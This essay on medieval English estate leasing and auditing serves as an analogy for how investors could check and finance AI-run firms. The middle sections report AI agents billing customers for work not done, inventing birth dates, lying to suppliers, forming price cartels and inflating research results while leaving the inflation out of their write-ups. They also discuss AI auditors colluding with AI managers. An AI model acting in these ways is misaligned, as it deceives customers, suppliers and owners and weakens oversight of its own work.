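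The bishop's officials began cautiously, and under Bishop Beaufort, in the early fifteenth century, first leases of 6, 9 or 12 years became standard. Renewals could run for 20 or 40 years. A short lease limited the damage if the officials had set the wrong rent or the tenant defaulted, because the bishop would soon get the land back. But it gave the tenant little reason to invest in the land.

The bishop resumed direct management at the end of a lease on 18 occasions, 12 of them after the first lease. This never happened after 1433, or on any manor that had been leased for more than nine years. Salter infers that the bishop lost the ability to go back. That is plausible, since an owner who stops running a farm loses experienced staff and knows less each year about what it earns. A simpler possibility is that the leases that lasted more than nine years were the ones that suited both sides.

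In 12 of the first leases, the new tenant had previously been the manor's reeve. The true number may be higher, because Salter counted only cases where the names were identical. Managers also became tenants elsewhere. The reeve of Chilbolton had taken over its demesne by 1444, and at Otford in Kent the archbishop of Canterbury's serjeant, a salaried manager, leased part of the demesne in 1402–03 for £3 6s 8d a year.

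Leasing to a former reeve put the farm in the hands of the person who knew it best. If a reeve had been concealing a tenth of the harvest, he could offer a rent higher than the recorded profit and still come out ahead. The lord would then recover some of the hidden income without discovering the concealment. But pushing the rent up this way required other bidders, or officials who could bargain well. A reeve with no rivals could have used his knowledge to get the land at a low rent.

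Salter argues that the lord and the tenant probably both knew how the land had performed, because they had seen the same accounts and harvests. On this view, the tenant paid a good rent because he expected to farm better or more cheaply than the lord could. Some studies suggest that peasant farming was about 10% more productive than a lord's management of a large holding. A peasant family with a typical holding also had spare labour, which it could use on the demesne.

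### Two leases at Crawley

At Crawley, another of the bishop's manors, the first lease failed and the second lasted for generations. The first began in 1407–08, when the reeve, William Cuppere, leased the farm for 12 years. Unusually, the rent was in grain. Cuppere promised 60 quarters of wheat a year (a quarter weighed about 512 pounds), or 50 if the price rose above 6s 8d a quarter, with similar terms for barley and oats. Four local men, one of them a former reeve, guaranteed payment.

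The price clause gave Cuppere some relief in bad years without requiring anyone to verify his own harvest, because wheat tended to be expensive when harvests were poor. He could misreport what he had grown, but he had little influence over the market price.

But the quantities were far too high. Salter compared them with the manor's harvests from 1389 onwards. The wheat harvest would have met the rent in only 3 of 13 years, the barley harvest in 2 of 14 and the oat harvest in 1 of 14. Cuppere could profit only by raising yields well above what was normal at Crawley.

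The bishop also continued to pay for ploughs and harvesting under the contract. Cuppere apparently kept any grain above the rent, so he had a reason to spend the bishop's money freely, and the bishop still had a reason to check the expenses.

By 1414 all three crops had fallen short. Each year the auditors valued the missing grain at market prices and added it to Cuppere's debt, which reached £10 8s 6d. The twelve-year lease ended after seven, and the bishop ran the farm directly for the next 35 years.

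The contract was a fixed claim in form, but like the rent of 390 in the earlier example, it was set too high to reduce auditing much. Cuppere could rarely deliver all the grain and had to account for the shortfall every Michaelmas, so the bishop still had to audit him and did not receive a steady income.

The second lease, in 1449, was much simpler. The tenant, Will Sely, also a former reeve, paid £6 13s 4d a year in cash, bore the costs of production and kept the crop. The bishop kept the sheep and supplied seed corn and draught animals, which Sely had to return when the lease ended. This duty dealt with part of the danger Columella saw in tenants, since it prevented them from eating or selling the farm's capital and leaving.

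In the years before 1449, growing grain at Crawley mostly lost money for the bishop, partly because of the cost of the harvest. That cost had stayed at about £5 7s a year since 1430 and seems to have become a customary payment to the villagers. The lease removed it immediately. Tenants surnamed Sely and Cuppere, probably relatives of the men in the first lease, then held the farm at the same rent for more than 70 years. Salter finds that the bishop's income improved on other leased manors too, and that many tenants appear to have met their obligations.

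### Did wages and grain prices force lords out?

Most historians explain the return to leasing by prices. *The Changing Role of Manorial Officers and Manor Courts* (Gibbs, 2023) summarises the account that grain prices stayed high for a generation after the Black Death, after which demesne farming became less profitable and lords leased the land.

The plague arrived in 1348, but most leasing came more than thirty years later. Munro (2012), in *The Late Medieval Decline of English Demesne Agriculture*, reviews studies of several large church estates that place the turning point around 1390, within a wider period from about 1380 to 1420. If labour shortages alone had made direct management unprofitable, lords should have leased out their farms sooner.

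Munro argues that lords leased out their farms because of a shortage of silver and gold coin. Prices rose after the plague, but from the later 1370s a shrinking money supply pushed them down. Between 1366–70 and 1421–25, grain prices fell by 37%, meat by 29% and wool by 21%. Most of the fall in grain prices had happened by 1376–80, just before the main wave of leasing. Wages did not fall with prices, so lords who farmed with hired workers got less for their grain while labour stayed expensive. From the 1360s to the 1390s, carpenters on several Winchester manors usually earned 4d a day, a third more than the legal maximum of 3d.

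Silkstead, a farm near Winchester owned by St Swithun's Priory, fits this explanation well. Hired workers did almost all the labour there, while most of the priory's manors also had tenants who owed unpaid work. By 1387 grain prices were falling and a ploughman's yearly wage had risen from 4s to 5s. The priory leased out Silkstead in 1396 for £4 a year. It continued to run Chilbolton, which relied on tenants' unpaid work, for almost another fifty years.

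But prices alone may not explain the switch to leasing, because a tenant also has to sell grain and pay for labour. If the farm's surplus falls from 80 to 30, a tenant will offer about 30 in rent where he once offered 80. In the simplest economic model, rents always adjust this way, so the lord becomes poorer but earns the same whether he leases or farms.

Prices can affect whether a lord farms his land or rents it out only if he and a tenant would farm it differently. Suppose a lord produces grain worth 200, pays 120 in wages and spends 5 on checking the reeve. A tenant with less equipment would produce grain worth only 170, but his labour would cost 100, because his family needs less supervision. Grain prices then fall by a fifth and wages rise by a tenth.

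| | Lord's income from direct management | Most a tenant could pay in rent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 − 120 − 5 = 75 | 170 − 100 = 70 |
| After the change | 160 − 132 − 5 = 23 | 136 − 110 = 26 |

The lord earns more by farming before the change and more by leasing after it. Labour has become more expensive relative to grain, which favours whoever uses less of it. Without the cost of checking, the lord would earn 28 from farming after the change and would still prefer to farm. In this example, it takes both the new prices and the cost of checking to make the lord lease.

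The accounts can't always explain why a lord leased out his land. At Otford, the archbishop farmed until 1444, partly to supply his household. The yearly labour bill had rarely come near £10 before about 1428, but it reached nearly £23 in the last year of direct management. A new archbishop had arrived in 1443, and local men were ready to take on the land. Du Boulay still finds no clear accounting reason for the lease.

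### Were lords getting rid of risk?

Salter proposes seeing the leases as a transfer of risk, in which the lord exchanged a volatile farming income for a steady payment. This describes the second Crawley lease well, but it doesn't easily explain why lords leased. A bishop with manors from London to Somerset could offset a bad harvest on one with a better harvest on another, although a bad season would hurt many of them together. A tenant with a single farm had no such protection. Normally, the poorer and less diversified side would be expected to buy insurance rather than provide it.

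The bishops did have an unusual need for dependable cash. They put up many buildings, and Bishop Wykeham founded a school and an Oxford college. Salter notes that the bishops' estate existed to raise money, while the monasteries of Battle and Durham used theirs to feed a community. A lord with such commitments might accept a lower average income in return for a reliable one. A tenant might accept the risk because, as Salter suggests, he expected to raise yields or save on labour. If so, the tenant's advantage as a farmer made the bargain possible, and the lord's steady income was one of its benefits.

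### How far does the timing support the checking explanation?

Lords had been paying auditors to check their reeves since the thirteenth century, so the need for checking cannot by itself explain why they leased in the 1390s and not in the 1290s. If anything, the earlier history counts against this explanation, because lords had given up fixed rents and built the audit system when farming was profitable enough to justify it.

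Checking managers may have become harder after the plague. At Silkstead no accounts survive from 1348 to 1355, and Turnbull reports that the later ones are noticeably worse, probably because the priory had less skilled clerks. The Dorset thefts also date from the 1350s. But these problems, like the plague itself, came a generation before most of the leases, so they don't easily explain the timing.

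Differences between manors give some support to the checking explanation. St Swithun's leased Westwood, in Wiltshire, as early as the late thirteenth century and again from 1381. Westwood was more than 50 miles from Winchester, and Greatrex (1995), in *The Reconciliation of Spiritual and Temporal Responsibilities*, thinks it is easy to see why the monks leased such remote land. But they did not lease their manors strictly in order of distance. They leased Silkstead, only about three miles from the priory, well before Chilbolton, which was farther away. One of the monks also rode more than 40 miles to Woolstone every year to arrange the sale of its wool.

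Tithes, the tenth of the harvest that farmers owed to the church, offer a different kind of test. A tithe owner received a share of the crop without paying to grow it, so high farm wages mattered much less. Dodds (2005), in *Managing tithes in the late middle ages*, finds that one major owner sometimes collected its tithes directly and sometimes sold them before the harvest. When it sold, the owner got a set price instead of a share of an unknown crop and no longer had to send anyone to count sheaves. Dodds also connects these decisions with market trends and the owner's need for grain, so they are only partial evidence about the role of checking.

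Some lords kept supervising their manors closely after leasing the demesnes, which suggests that avoiding supervision was not the main purpose of leasing. Greatrex finds that the monks of St Swithun's kept visiting their manors even after they had leased most of the demesnes. At Otford a serjeant continued to present accounts for the leased land and the archbishop's residence. The tenant of New College, Oxford, at Adderbury paid a fixed rent but still submitted yearly accounts between 1408 and 1419, according to the Oxfordshire Record Society. He was handling the college's money for a new church chancel, and the fixed rent gave the college no way to check how he spent it. Leasing the demesne could remove only part of the work, because lords still had to collect rents from other tenants, hold courts and maintain buildings.

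The timing therefore gives limited support to the idea that lords leased their farms because of the cost of checking their managers. Falling grain prices and high wages better explain the wave of leases after 1380. The cost of checking helps explain why some lords accepted a minimum return from their reeves, and it probably led lords to lease farms where direct management would otherwise have paid about as well.

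Even then, a lord could not set a sensible rent without knowing what the land could produce. The bishop of Winchester's officials had two centuries of audited accounts, yet the first rent they set at Crawley was more than the farm could support. Investors in a new AI-run firm would have no such record when they set the face value of their claim.

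## Can people check what an AI-run firm earns?

To judge whether an AI-run firm has paid a fair dividend, a shareholder has to find out how much cash came in, whether the firm paid fair prices to connected companies, and whether the money it kept serves the shareholders. AI auditors could make it much cheaper to trace the cash, and they would help check the prices. It would still be difficult to judge whether the firm is reinvesting in the shareholders' interest, even with perfect records.

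### Cash, prices and reinvestment

Cash is the easiest thing to check, because the bank keeps its own record. The firm's accounts are less reliable, since companies often record a sale when they have done the work and sent the bill, before the customer pays. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven AI agents that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One of them, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Accounts that treated invoices as sales would have shown $12,431 of income for the whole experiment, but no customer had paid anything.

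Prices between connected companies are harder to check, because every record can be genuine. Suppose a firm earns 400 before paying for computing, and buys the computing from a company that belongs to its controlling owner. If a fair price is 100 and the firm pays 180, outsiders with a half share receive 110 instead of 150. The invoice is real and the payment appears in the bank's records. To find the missing 40, an auditor must know what an unrelated buyer would have paid. If the developer rents a model only to its own firms, there may be no such buyer.

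Computing can be the largest cost of a small AI-run business. The seven agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on everything else. In an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent's cash fell by $99.50 in a day, but Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, and the difference is presumably computing. A developer that supplied computing to such firms could move much of their profit to itself by raising its price.

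Reinvestment is the hardest to check, because the auditor has to judge what the spending will bring in and what the firm could have done instead. Medieval auditors had the same trouble judging a reeve's farming from his accounts. Suppose an honest manager runs projects that cost 100 each and succeed one time in four, returning 600, while a dishonest manager runs projects that never return anything to the owner. The owner starts out thinking the manager is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. After eight failures in a row, the owner has spent 800 and should still give the manager one chance in eleven of being honest. If each project takes two years, the owner has waited 16 years.

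The holder of a fixed claim can ignore these questions as long as the payments arrive. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an AI model runs a vending machine for a year, the agent owes a fixed fee of $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Whoever collects the fee does not need to know what the machine sold, what the stock should have cost or whether a new product was a good idea.

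A firm that pays its bondholders on time may still be unsound. It can raise the money by borrowing more or selling equipment, and the bondholders may not learn of the trouble until the firm misses a payment.

### When AI agents ran businesses

In the vending simulation, each model starts with $500 and finds suppliers by email, some of whom try to cheat it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, scores the models only on their final bank balance. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance over five runs, about $15,500, and the top score had been rising by roughly $800 a month.

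Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. In a second phase, Anthropic used better models and tools, added machines in New York and London, and found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But people could still manipulate the agent. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded another AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An owner who saw only the takings from such a machine could not tell whether the manager was dishonest, gullible or unlucky.

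Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. NBC News reports that Luna negotiates with suppliers and places orders with a credit card, and that it hired the two people who look after the shop. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. In September 2026 the shop was losing money fast.

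The newest of these tests, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, dates from December 2026. Three leading models each launched five real online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money, for a total loss of $2,742. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) points out that this total excludes the cost of computing.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. It sold nothing, and it turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised heavily and lost an average of $203. An owner with perfectly accurate accounts would still have ranked Astra first, because accounts do not list the sales that a manager refused. The figures cover only 77 hours, which is too short to tell whether Fable's advertising would eventually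 have paid for itself.

The agents also differed in honesty. Gemini 4 Neon, the third model, twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it also promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, but other Claude models lied to suppliers and formed price cartels in Andon Labs' simulations, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. So good conduct in one setting is weak evidence of how a related model will behave in another.

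In these cases the agents mostly misled outsiders. The closest parallel to misleading an owner comes from AI research, which is a form of reinvestment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training AI models, with 3,000 hours each on graphics processors. Epoch compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

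Both models reported more than this. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, though the transcripts show both had recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye do not call the write-ups directly untrue, and they are unsure whether the models were cheating deliberately or were confused. Either way, people had to check every result, and an auditor who looked only for false statements might have passed both reports.

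Owen and Bye could also check the models' work against a published answer, which shareholders would not have when their firm spends money on something new.

These tests are weak evidence of how a large AI-run firm would report its profits. The businesses lasted days or months and had little money, and the people who set them up could look at the bank accounts and computers at any time, so the agents had little opportunity to hide earnings. The tests also included no group of connected companies and almost no long-term investment, which would cause most of the difficulty in checking profits. But a large firm also deals with tax authorities, lenders and big customers, whose records an auditor can compare with the firm's own, so size could make checking easier in some ways. The small tests cannot show whether this would outweigh the added difficulty.

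### Complete records and cheap auditors

There are good reasons to think AI-run firms will be easier to check than firms run by people. Much of what human managers know and intend is never written down. An AI manager works through messages, payments and commands that computers can record in full, and an auditor can copy the whole record without disturbing the business.

An AI-run firm's records will be long. One simulated year in Andon Labs' vending test produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A person working full-time would need roughly one and a half to two and a half years to read it all. At $1 per million tokens, an AI auditor could read it for $60 to $100.

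At such prices, shareholders could have every transaction examined every year. They would no longer need random audits, and a fixed rent would save an owner almost nothing.

Auditors could also test an AI manager by giving a copy of it an apparently safe chance to hide money and seeing what it does. Nobody can test a person this way. The test is informative only if the copy cannot tell it from ordinary business.

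Owen and Bye's experience supports part of this case, since the transcripts showed what the write-ups had left out. But they ran the experiment on their own system. In a real firm, somebody has to make sure the manager cannot edit the log or do business through another company whose log the auditor never sees. Records from banks, customers and computing suppliers help, because the manager does not control them. Even a complete log contains only what the firm did, so the auditor still has to guess what better investments would have earned.

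### Who checks the auditor?

If 10,000 small investors each spend 10 to check the same firm, they spend 100,000 to learn one number. The economist Douglas Diamond argued in 1984 that they should hire a single monitor, such as a bank, to check the firm once on behalf of all of them. But the investors cannot see what the bank collects, so they have the same problem with the bank as they had with the firm.

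Diamond's solution was to give the investors a fixed claim on the bank. The bank promises them, as depositors, a set sum and suffers a penalty if it fails to pay. It keeps whatever is left, which gives it a reason to monitor its borrowers carefully. Because it lends to many firms, good luck at one usually offsets bad luck at another, so the bank rarely defaults and its depositors have almost nothing to check.

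Suppose the bank finances 100 firms, each of which pays it either 0 or 200 a year with equal chance, and promises depositors 8,000 of the 10,000 it expects to collect. The bank falls short in fewer than 2% of years if the firms succeed or fail independently, but in half of all years if one AI system runs them all and they succeed or fail together. Widespread use of a few AI models could therefore weaken the diversification that Diamond's bank relies on.

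His argument also gives only limited support to shares, because the bank could hold shares in AI-run firms while the people behind it still lived on a fixed claim. A fund that passed on its dividends would give them something closer to a share, but they would then have to trust or check the fund.

An auditor who works for a flat fee has less reason to be careful than Diamond's bank has. If a manager has hidden 200 and the auditor earns 10 for an honest report, the manager can offer the auditor more than 10 to stay silent. The owner could let the auditor keep part of any hidden money it finds, but then the auditor could gain by falsely accusing honest managers.

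Audits are less reliable if the auditor and the manager run on the same model. Even if both are honest, the auditor may overlook whatever the manager overlooked. Suppose each of two auditors misses a certain kind of false entry 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If they are copies with identical blind spots, both miss it 20% of the time, and the second audit catches nothing the first missed. If the manager is dishonest and diverts money to some project of its own, an auditor that has the same goal may hide the diversion without being bribed.

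There is little direct evidence on AI auditors. The price cartels in Andon Labs' simulations show that AI agents can cooperate against the people they deal with. In the competitive version, agents can collaborate and trade, but each is scored separately. A cartel can raise every member's score, so the agents had an obvious reason to join one. But an auditor gains nothing from a manager's hidden profit unless the manager shares it or the two have the same goal. A more useful experiment would have a paid AI auditor examine an AI manager that profits from concealment, and compare pairs that share a model with pairs that do not.

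### When audits make mistakes

Duncan and Nolan's case for debt when audits are unreliable starts from the fact that heavy penalties let an investor audit rarely. Suppose a manager could gain 150 by hiding earnings, and audits always catch a liar. A penalty of 600 deters the lie if the investor audits a quarter of low reports, while a penalty of 150 deters it only if the investor audits all of them.

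Suppose that one audit in 20 wrongly accuses an honest manager. Under the rare audits, an honest manager who reports low earnings has a 1.25% chance of losing 600. If the investor audits every low report, the manager has a 5% chance of losing 150. The average loss is 7.5 in both cases, but a manager who dislikes risk will much prefer the smaller penalty, because the accusation comes in a year when earnings were already low.

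So the two sides agree on lighter penalties, which deter lying only if audits are frequent. As in Townsend's model, audits are worth their cost only after reports of low earnings, so the result is ordinary debt.

Duncan and Nolan prove that the best contract can change with how much an audit reveals, but not that it always does. In their numerical example, a small firm's earnings depend on six things, each of which can go well or badly, and an audit reveals only some of them. If audits reveal nothing, the best contract is a fixed payment with no audits. If they reveal one or two of the six, it is ordinary debt. As they reveal more, the best contract comes to resemble a share.

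Duncan and Nolan also estimate that a business owner whose audits reveal only one of the six would give up 3.35% of their initial wealth for perfect audits. They measure the cost of such transparency by the expense of selling shares to the public, about 6.3%. On these figures, AI would have to cut the cost by nearly half before the owner would pay for it. Part of the 6.3% is legal and underwriting fees, which cheap auditors might not reduce much.

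The argument assumes that the manager dislikes risk. If an AI manager cared only about averages, it would treat a small chance of a heavy penalty the same as a certain, lighter penalty with the same average, and random audits would keep their advantage. But people with their own savings in the firm would still mind the risk of losing them after a false accusation.

This result comes mainly from false accusations. Duncan and Nolan find that the best contract hardly changes if audits only occasionally miss a lie. But collusion or a shared model could make missed lies common, which would directly reduce what shareholders receive.

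### When cheaper checking would favour shares

In the earlier example, the firm earns 0, 100 or 400 with equal chance. With an honest manager, a half share brings in 30 a year more on average than a promise of 80. A shareholder can afford to spend some of this 30 on audits and lose some to whatever the audits miss. If the shareholder pays for an audit every year and the holder of the promise pays for none, the share remains the better claim until the manager hides the following fraction of earnings.

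| Cost of a yearly audit | Fraction the manager can hide before the promise of 80 pays more |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 0 | 36% |

Cutting the cost of an audit from 10 to 1 helps the shareholder considerably, but cutting it from 1 to nothing adds only about one percentage point. Once audits are cheap, the choice between a fixed claim and a share depends mainly on how much the auditors miss.

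Falling audit costs would therefore make shares the better claim if auditors rarely missed hidden money and rarely accused honest managers. For audits to be this accurate, owners would probably have to choose and pay the auditors themselves, and the auditors would have to run on a different model from the manager's. The auditors would also need access to the books of both the firm and its connected companies. Shareholders would need the power to recover the money or replace the manager after a bad report.

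Even then, a firm could report all its profit truthfully and keep all of it for projects that no auditor can judge. Shareholders could guard against this by requiring the firm to pay out a set fraction of its cash profit each year and to get their consent before keeping more. This rule would suit a mature firm better than a young one, which may have good reasons to reinvest everything it earns.

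## What can people do if an AI-run firm stops paying?

When a firm misses a payment, its creditor does not know whether the firm had a terrible year and cannot pay, or has the money and is unwilling to pay. If the firm cannot pay, waiting is often best, because a firm that survives may recover. But if a creditor waits whenever a debtor claims it cannot pay, debtors that can pay will often make the same claim.

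An audit could show which of the two cases applies, if someone will pay for it. But if the manager has already moved the money beyond the reach of any court, the auditor can only tell the creditor how much is gone, and the creditor can recover only what the manager could not move.

### How much a threat of seizure can collect

Hart and Moore (1998), in *Default and Renegotiation*, build a theory of debt on this threat. In their model, a manager borrows to buy assets, which produce earnings on two dates and are worthless after the second. The manager can divert all the cash, for example by selling the firm's output cheaply to another company the manager owns, but not the assets. The manager and the creditor both know what the firm has earned and what its assets would sell for, but neither can prove these amounts to a court, so the contract cannot make the payment depend on earnings. Instead,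 it sets a fixed payment and lets the creditor seize the assets if the manager does not pay.

Seizure is the worst outcome the manager can face in this model. Hart and Moore leave out prison because a manager could always blame bad luck for the missing income, and a jury would struggle to disprove it. They leave out private punishment because a creditor gains nothing by paying for it once the money is gone.

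After a default, the manager and the creditor can bargain. Suppose the firm holds 100 in cash and its assets will earn another 500 under the present manager. If the creditor seized the assets and sold them or used them without the manager, it would get 60, which is called the liquidation value. If the manager makes a final offer, it will offer 60, and the creditor will accept because seizure would bring no more.

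A creditor who makes the final offer can collect more, but it must leave the manager something worth 100, because the manager could refuse and keep its 100 in cash. The creditor can demand all the cash and sell four fifths of the assets for 48, leaving the manager a fifth of the firm, which will earn 100. The creditor then collects 148, but the sale destroys 400 of future earnings. If each side is equally likely to make the final offer, the creditor will collect 104 on average.

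The manager will pay what it owes only if it could not bargain for a smaller payment. When the manager has all the bargaining power, it pays a debt of 60 in full but talks a debt of 200 down to 60. Creditors can then expect only about 60 from a firm worth 500 under its manager. Bondholders scattered around the world would probably struggle to make a joint final offer to an AI manager that can negotiate all day, so the lower figure of 60 seems the safer guide for them.

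The same bargaining can hurt a debtor that truly cannot pay. Suppose the firm has only 40 in cash. The creditor can get 60 by seizing the assets, so it will not settle for 40. To raise the other 20, the manager must sell a third of the assets, which would have earned 167. Both sides would gain if the creditor waited for the rest and took 50 from the later earnings. But the creditor will not wait, because the assets will be worthless by then and the manager will have no reason to pay.

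Hart and Moore's central assumption is that the manager can divert the cash but not the assets. They warn that if the manager can divert both, the investor "has no leverage at all".

English lords had good security by this standard. Nobody could carry off the land, and a neighbour could farm it. When Cuppere's arrears mounted at Crawley, the bishop took the farm back.

### Who could run the seized assets?

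A data center comes closest to land. A manager cannot easily move its building, cooling equipment or connection to the power grid, and another company can use them. *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Cipher sold bonds yielding 6.25% to build a data center in Texas that Amazon had leased for 15 years. A new owner that took over the building could collect the same rent from Amazon, so the building's value depends relatively little on Cipher's managers.

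Chips make worse security. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to the AI company xAI in June 2025. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) near Memphis, and rent it to other companies until they recover their money. McNulty doubts that lenders would want to do this. A cluster's value depends on how well it is running and on whether the team that knows its quirks is still there. Roughly 9% of modern data-center GPUs fail each year, so about a quarter would fail within three years if nobody replaced them.

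A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may be worth more than the chips, and they are much easier to divert because they can be copied as a file. A dishonest manager could send a copy abroad before the firm defaulted, and the creditor would then seize weights that competitors might also have. Courts could forbid anyone to use the stolen copy, but only within their jurisdiction. Weights also lose value whenever someone releases a better model.

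AI could improve the creditor's position by making the manager easier to replace. In Hart and Moore's model, the gap between 500 and 60 exists because only the present manager can produce the 500. Human managers take much of what they know with them when they leave. But if a firm rents its AI manager from a developer that will rent the same model to anyone, creditors could seize the business and install another copy. If the new copy could earn 450 with the old one's records, the liquidation value would be close to 450, and the debtor would have little room to bargain.

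This would not work if the manager had deleted the records, or if the developer belonged to the same group as the defaulting firm and refused to supply a copy. If the first manager diverted money because of goals it acquired in training, its replacement might do the same.

### Collecting before the chips wear out

Creditors can protect themselves by requiring repayment faster than the assets lose value. SpaceX, for example, signed a lease in December 2026 for up to $51.3 billion of GPUs. It pays 15% of the cost of each batch of chips at the start and repays the other 85% in 19 equal quarterly instalments, with interest, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

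The table applies this schedule to chips that cost 100 and compares the remaining debt, without interest, with two guesses about their resale value.

| Years since purchase | Still owed | Value if chips lose 30% a year | Value if chips lose 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 49 | 49 | 36 |
| 3 | 31 | 34 | 22 |
| 4 | 13 | 24 | 13 |

If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, their owner could recover roughly all of the debt by selling them at any point. If they lose 40%, a sale in any of the first three years would leave 7 to 13 of the debt unpaid.

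CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, expects its equipment to last six years but repays its recent loans in about four and a half. For one $2.6 billion loan, lenders advanced only 70% of the cost of the GPUs. The customer contracts behind that loan last about three years on average (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). The lenders still took some risk on old chips, because CoreWeave has to find customers for three-year-old chips for the rest of the term.

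Such schedules suit a lender, but they are awkward for someone who wants an income for life. A landlord still has the land when a tenant leaves, but a person who needs to live on chip loans for 40 years would have to lend the money again about every five years, and each time the firm could decide it no longer needed the loan.

### What recent lenders to AI companies received

Two large deals for Anthropic's chips show what lenders have been asking for. In both, a separate company borrows the money, owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic. In the first, a $35 billion deal in June 2026, the chip designer Broadcom promised to protect the senior lenders, who have first claim on repayment. According to *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese-language account by 董, if Anthropic misses its lease payments for long enough, the separate company sells the chips and Broadcom pays the senior lenders whatever they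 are still owed.

Most of the senior debt paid 5.75%, while the junior debt, which Broadcom did not guarantee, paid 8.5%. Part of this gap reflects the fact that junior lenders are repaid after senior lenders, so it overstates the value of the guarantee alone.

The second deal, in October, was for $63 billion. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reports that about $43.5 billion of this was senior debt, again with support from Broadcom. The investment firm Blackstone committed to part of the junior debt at 10% interest, according to 财联社's *Anthropic也要付10%高息，AI债市怎么了？* (2026).

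张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* reports that some investors who bid for the June debt could not see Anthropic's financial figures beforehand. This is evidence that a fixed claim can attract money from people who have not checked the borrower's earnings. But if Anthropic stopped paying, the investors could sell the chips and Broadcom would pay the difference, so they needed to check Broadcom instead. Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion in cash in May 2026. The rating agency Moody's called it one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it took part in several such deals in a short time.

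Other lenders also consider who backs a loan. CoreWeave pays about 7% on a loan backed by Meta's contract and the equipment serving Meta, and 9% to 15% on loans that CoreWeave guarantees itself, though the 15% loan is also the oldest, from 2023. Lambda, another company that rents out computing, borrowed $1 billion at 6.78%. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) attributes the loan's high credit rating to its design around contracts with two financially strong customers.

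Borrowers without such customers pay higher interest rates. Fermi, which has only a non-binding letter of intent from a tenant for the campus it is building, pays 12.3% to 16.9% on its equipment loans. The startup Volta's $5 billion debt package for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway included a loan yielding more than 11%. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw the deal's high interest and a provision about credit ratings as signs that lenders were nervous.

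In the cheapest of these deals, then, the lender can rely on a financially strong company other than the borrower for repayment. That arrangement would be harder to repeat in an economy where most firms' customers and guarantors were also AI-run. The deals are also better evidence of whether AI companies will be able to pay than of whether they will be willing, because people still manage all of these borrowers and a court could order any of them to hand over its chips.

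### Could shareholders take the assets back instead?

If the threat of seizure makes managers pay, shareholders might be able to use it too. *Outside Equity* (Myers, 2000) models a firm whose insiders can capture all its cash. Its outside shareholders cannot prove what it earned, but they have enforceable rights to its assets. To keep those assets, the insiders must invest some of their own money and pay a dividend each year just large enough to persuade the shareholders to stay for another year.

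Suppose shareholders could take back assets worth 60 today and earn 10% elsewhere. If they leave the assets in the firm, they will want 66 by next year. If the assets will still be worth 60 then, a dividend of 6 is enough. If the assets are chips that will be worth only 40, the dividend must be 26. The shareholders can calculate the dividend they need without knowing whether the firm earned 100 or 1,000.

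Fluck (1995) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Optimality of Debt versus Outside Equity*, but relies on a different right. Shareholders can dismiss managers however well or badly the firm has done. Because shares never expire, managers who want to keep their jobs have a lasting reason to pay dividends, even though they could divert the cash.

Given these results, debt is much less distinctive than it seemed, because a share can also produce an income without audits if its owners can take back the assets or replace the manager. But in the example that income depends on what the assets would sell for, so the shareholder gets little of the 1,000 that the firm earned in a good year, and a share that works only through the threat of seizure pays much like a bond.

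Debt still has some advantages. A missed payment is an obvious signal to act, whereas shareholders have to decide whether a dividend is too low and then gather enough votes to act. Debt also limits what investors can demand. In Hart and Moore's model, a manager that pays what it owes keeps the rest and can reinvest it, which is most useful in good years. If shareholders could take the assets at any time, they might demand more whenever the firm did well, and a manager that expected this would have less reason to build anything. Myers's model therefore works only if something limits how readily shareholders intervene, such as an agreement with the insiders or the cost of organizing many shareholders.

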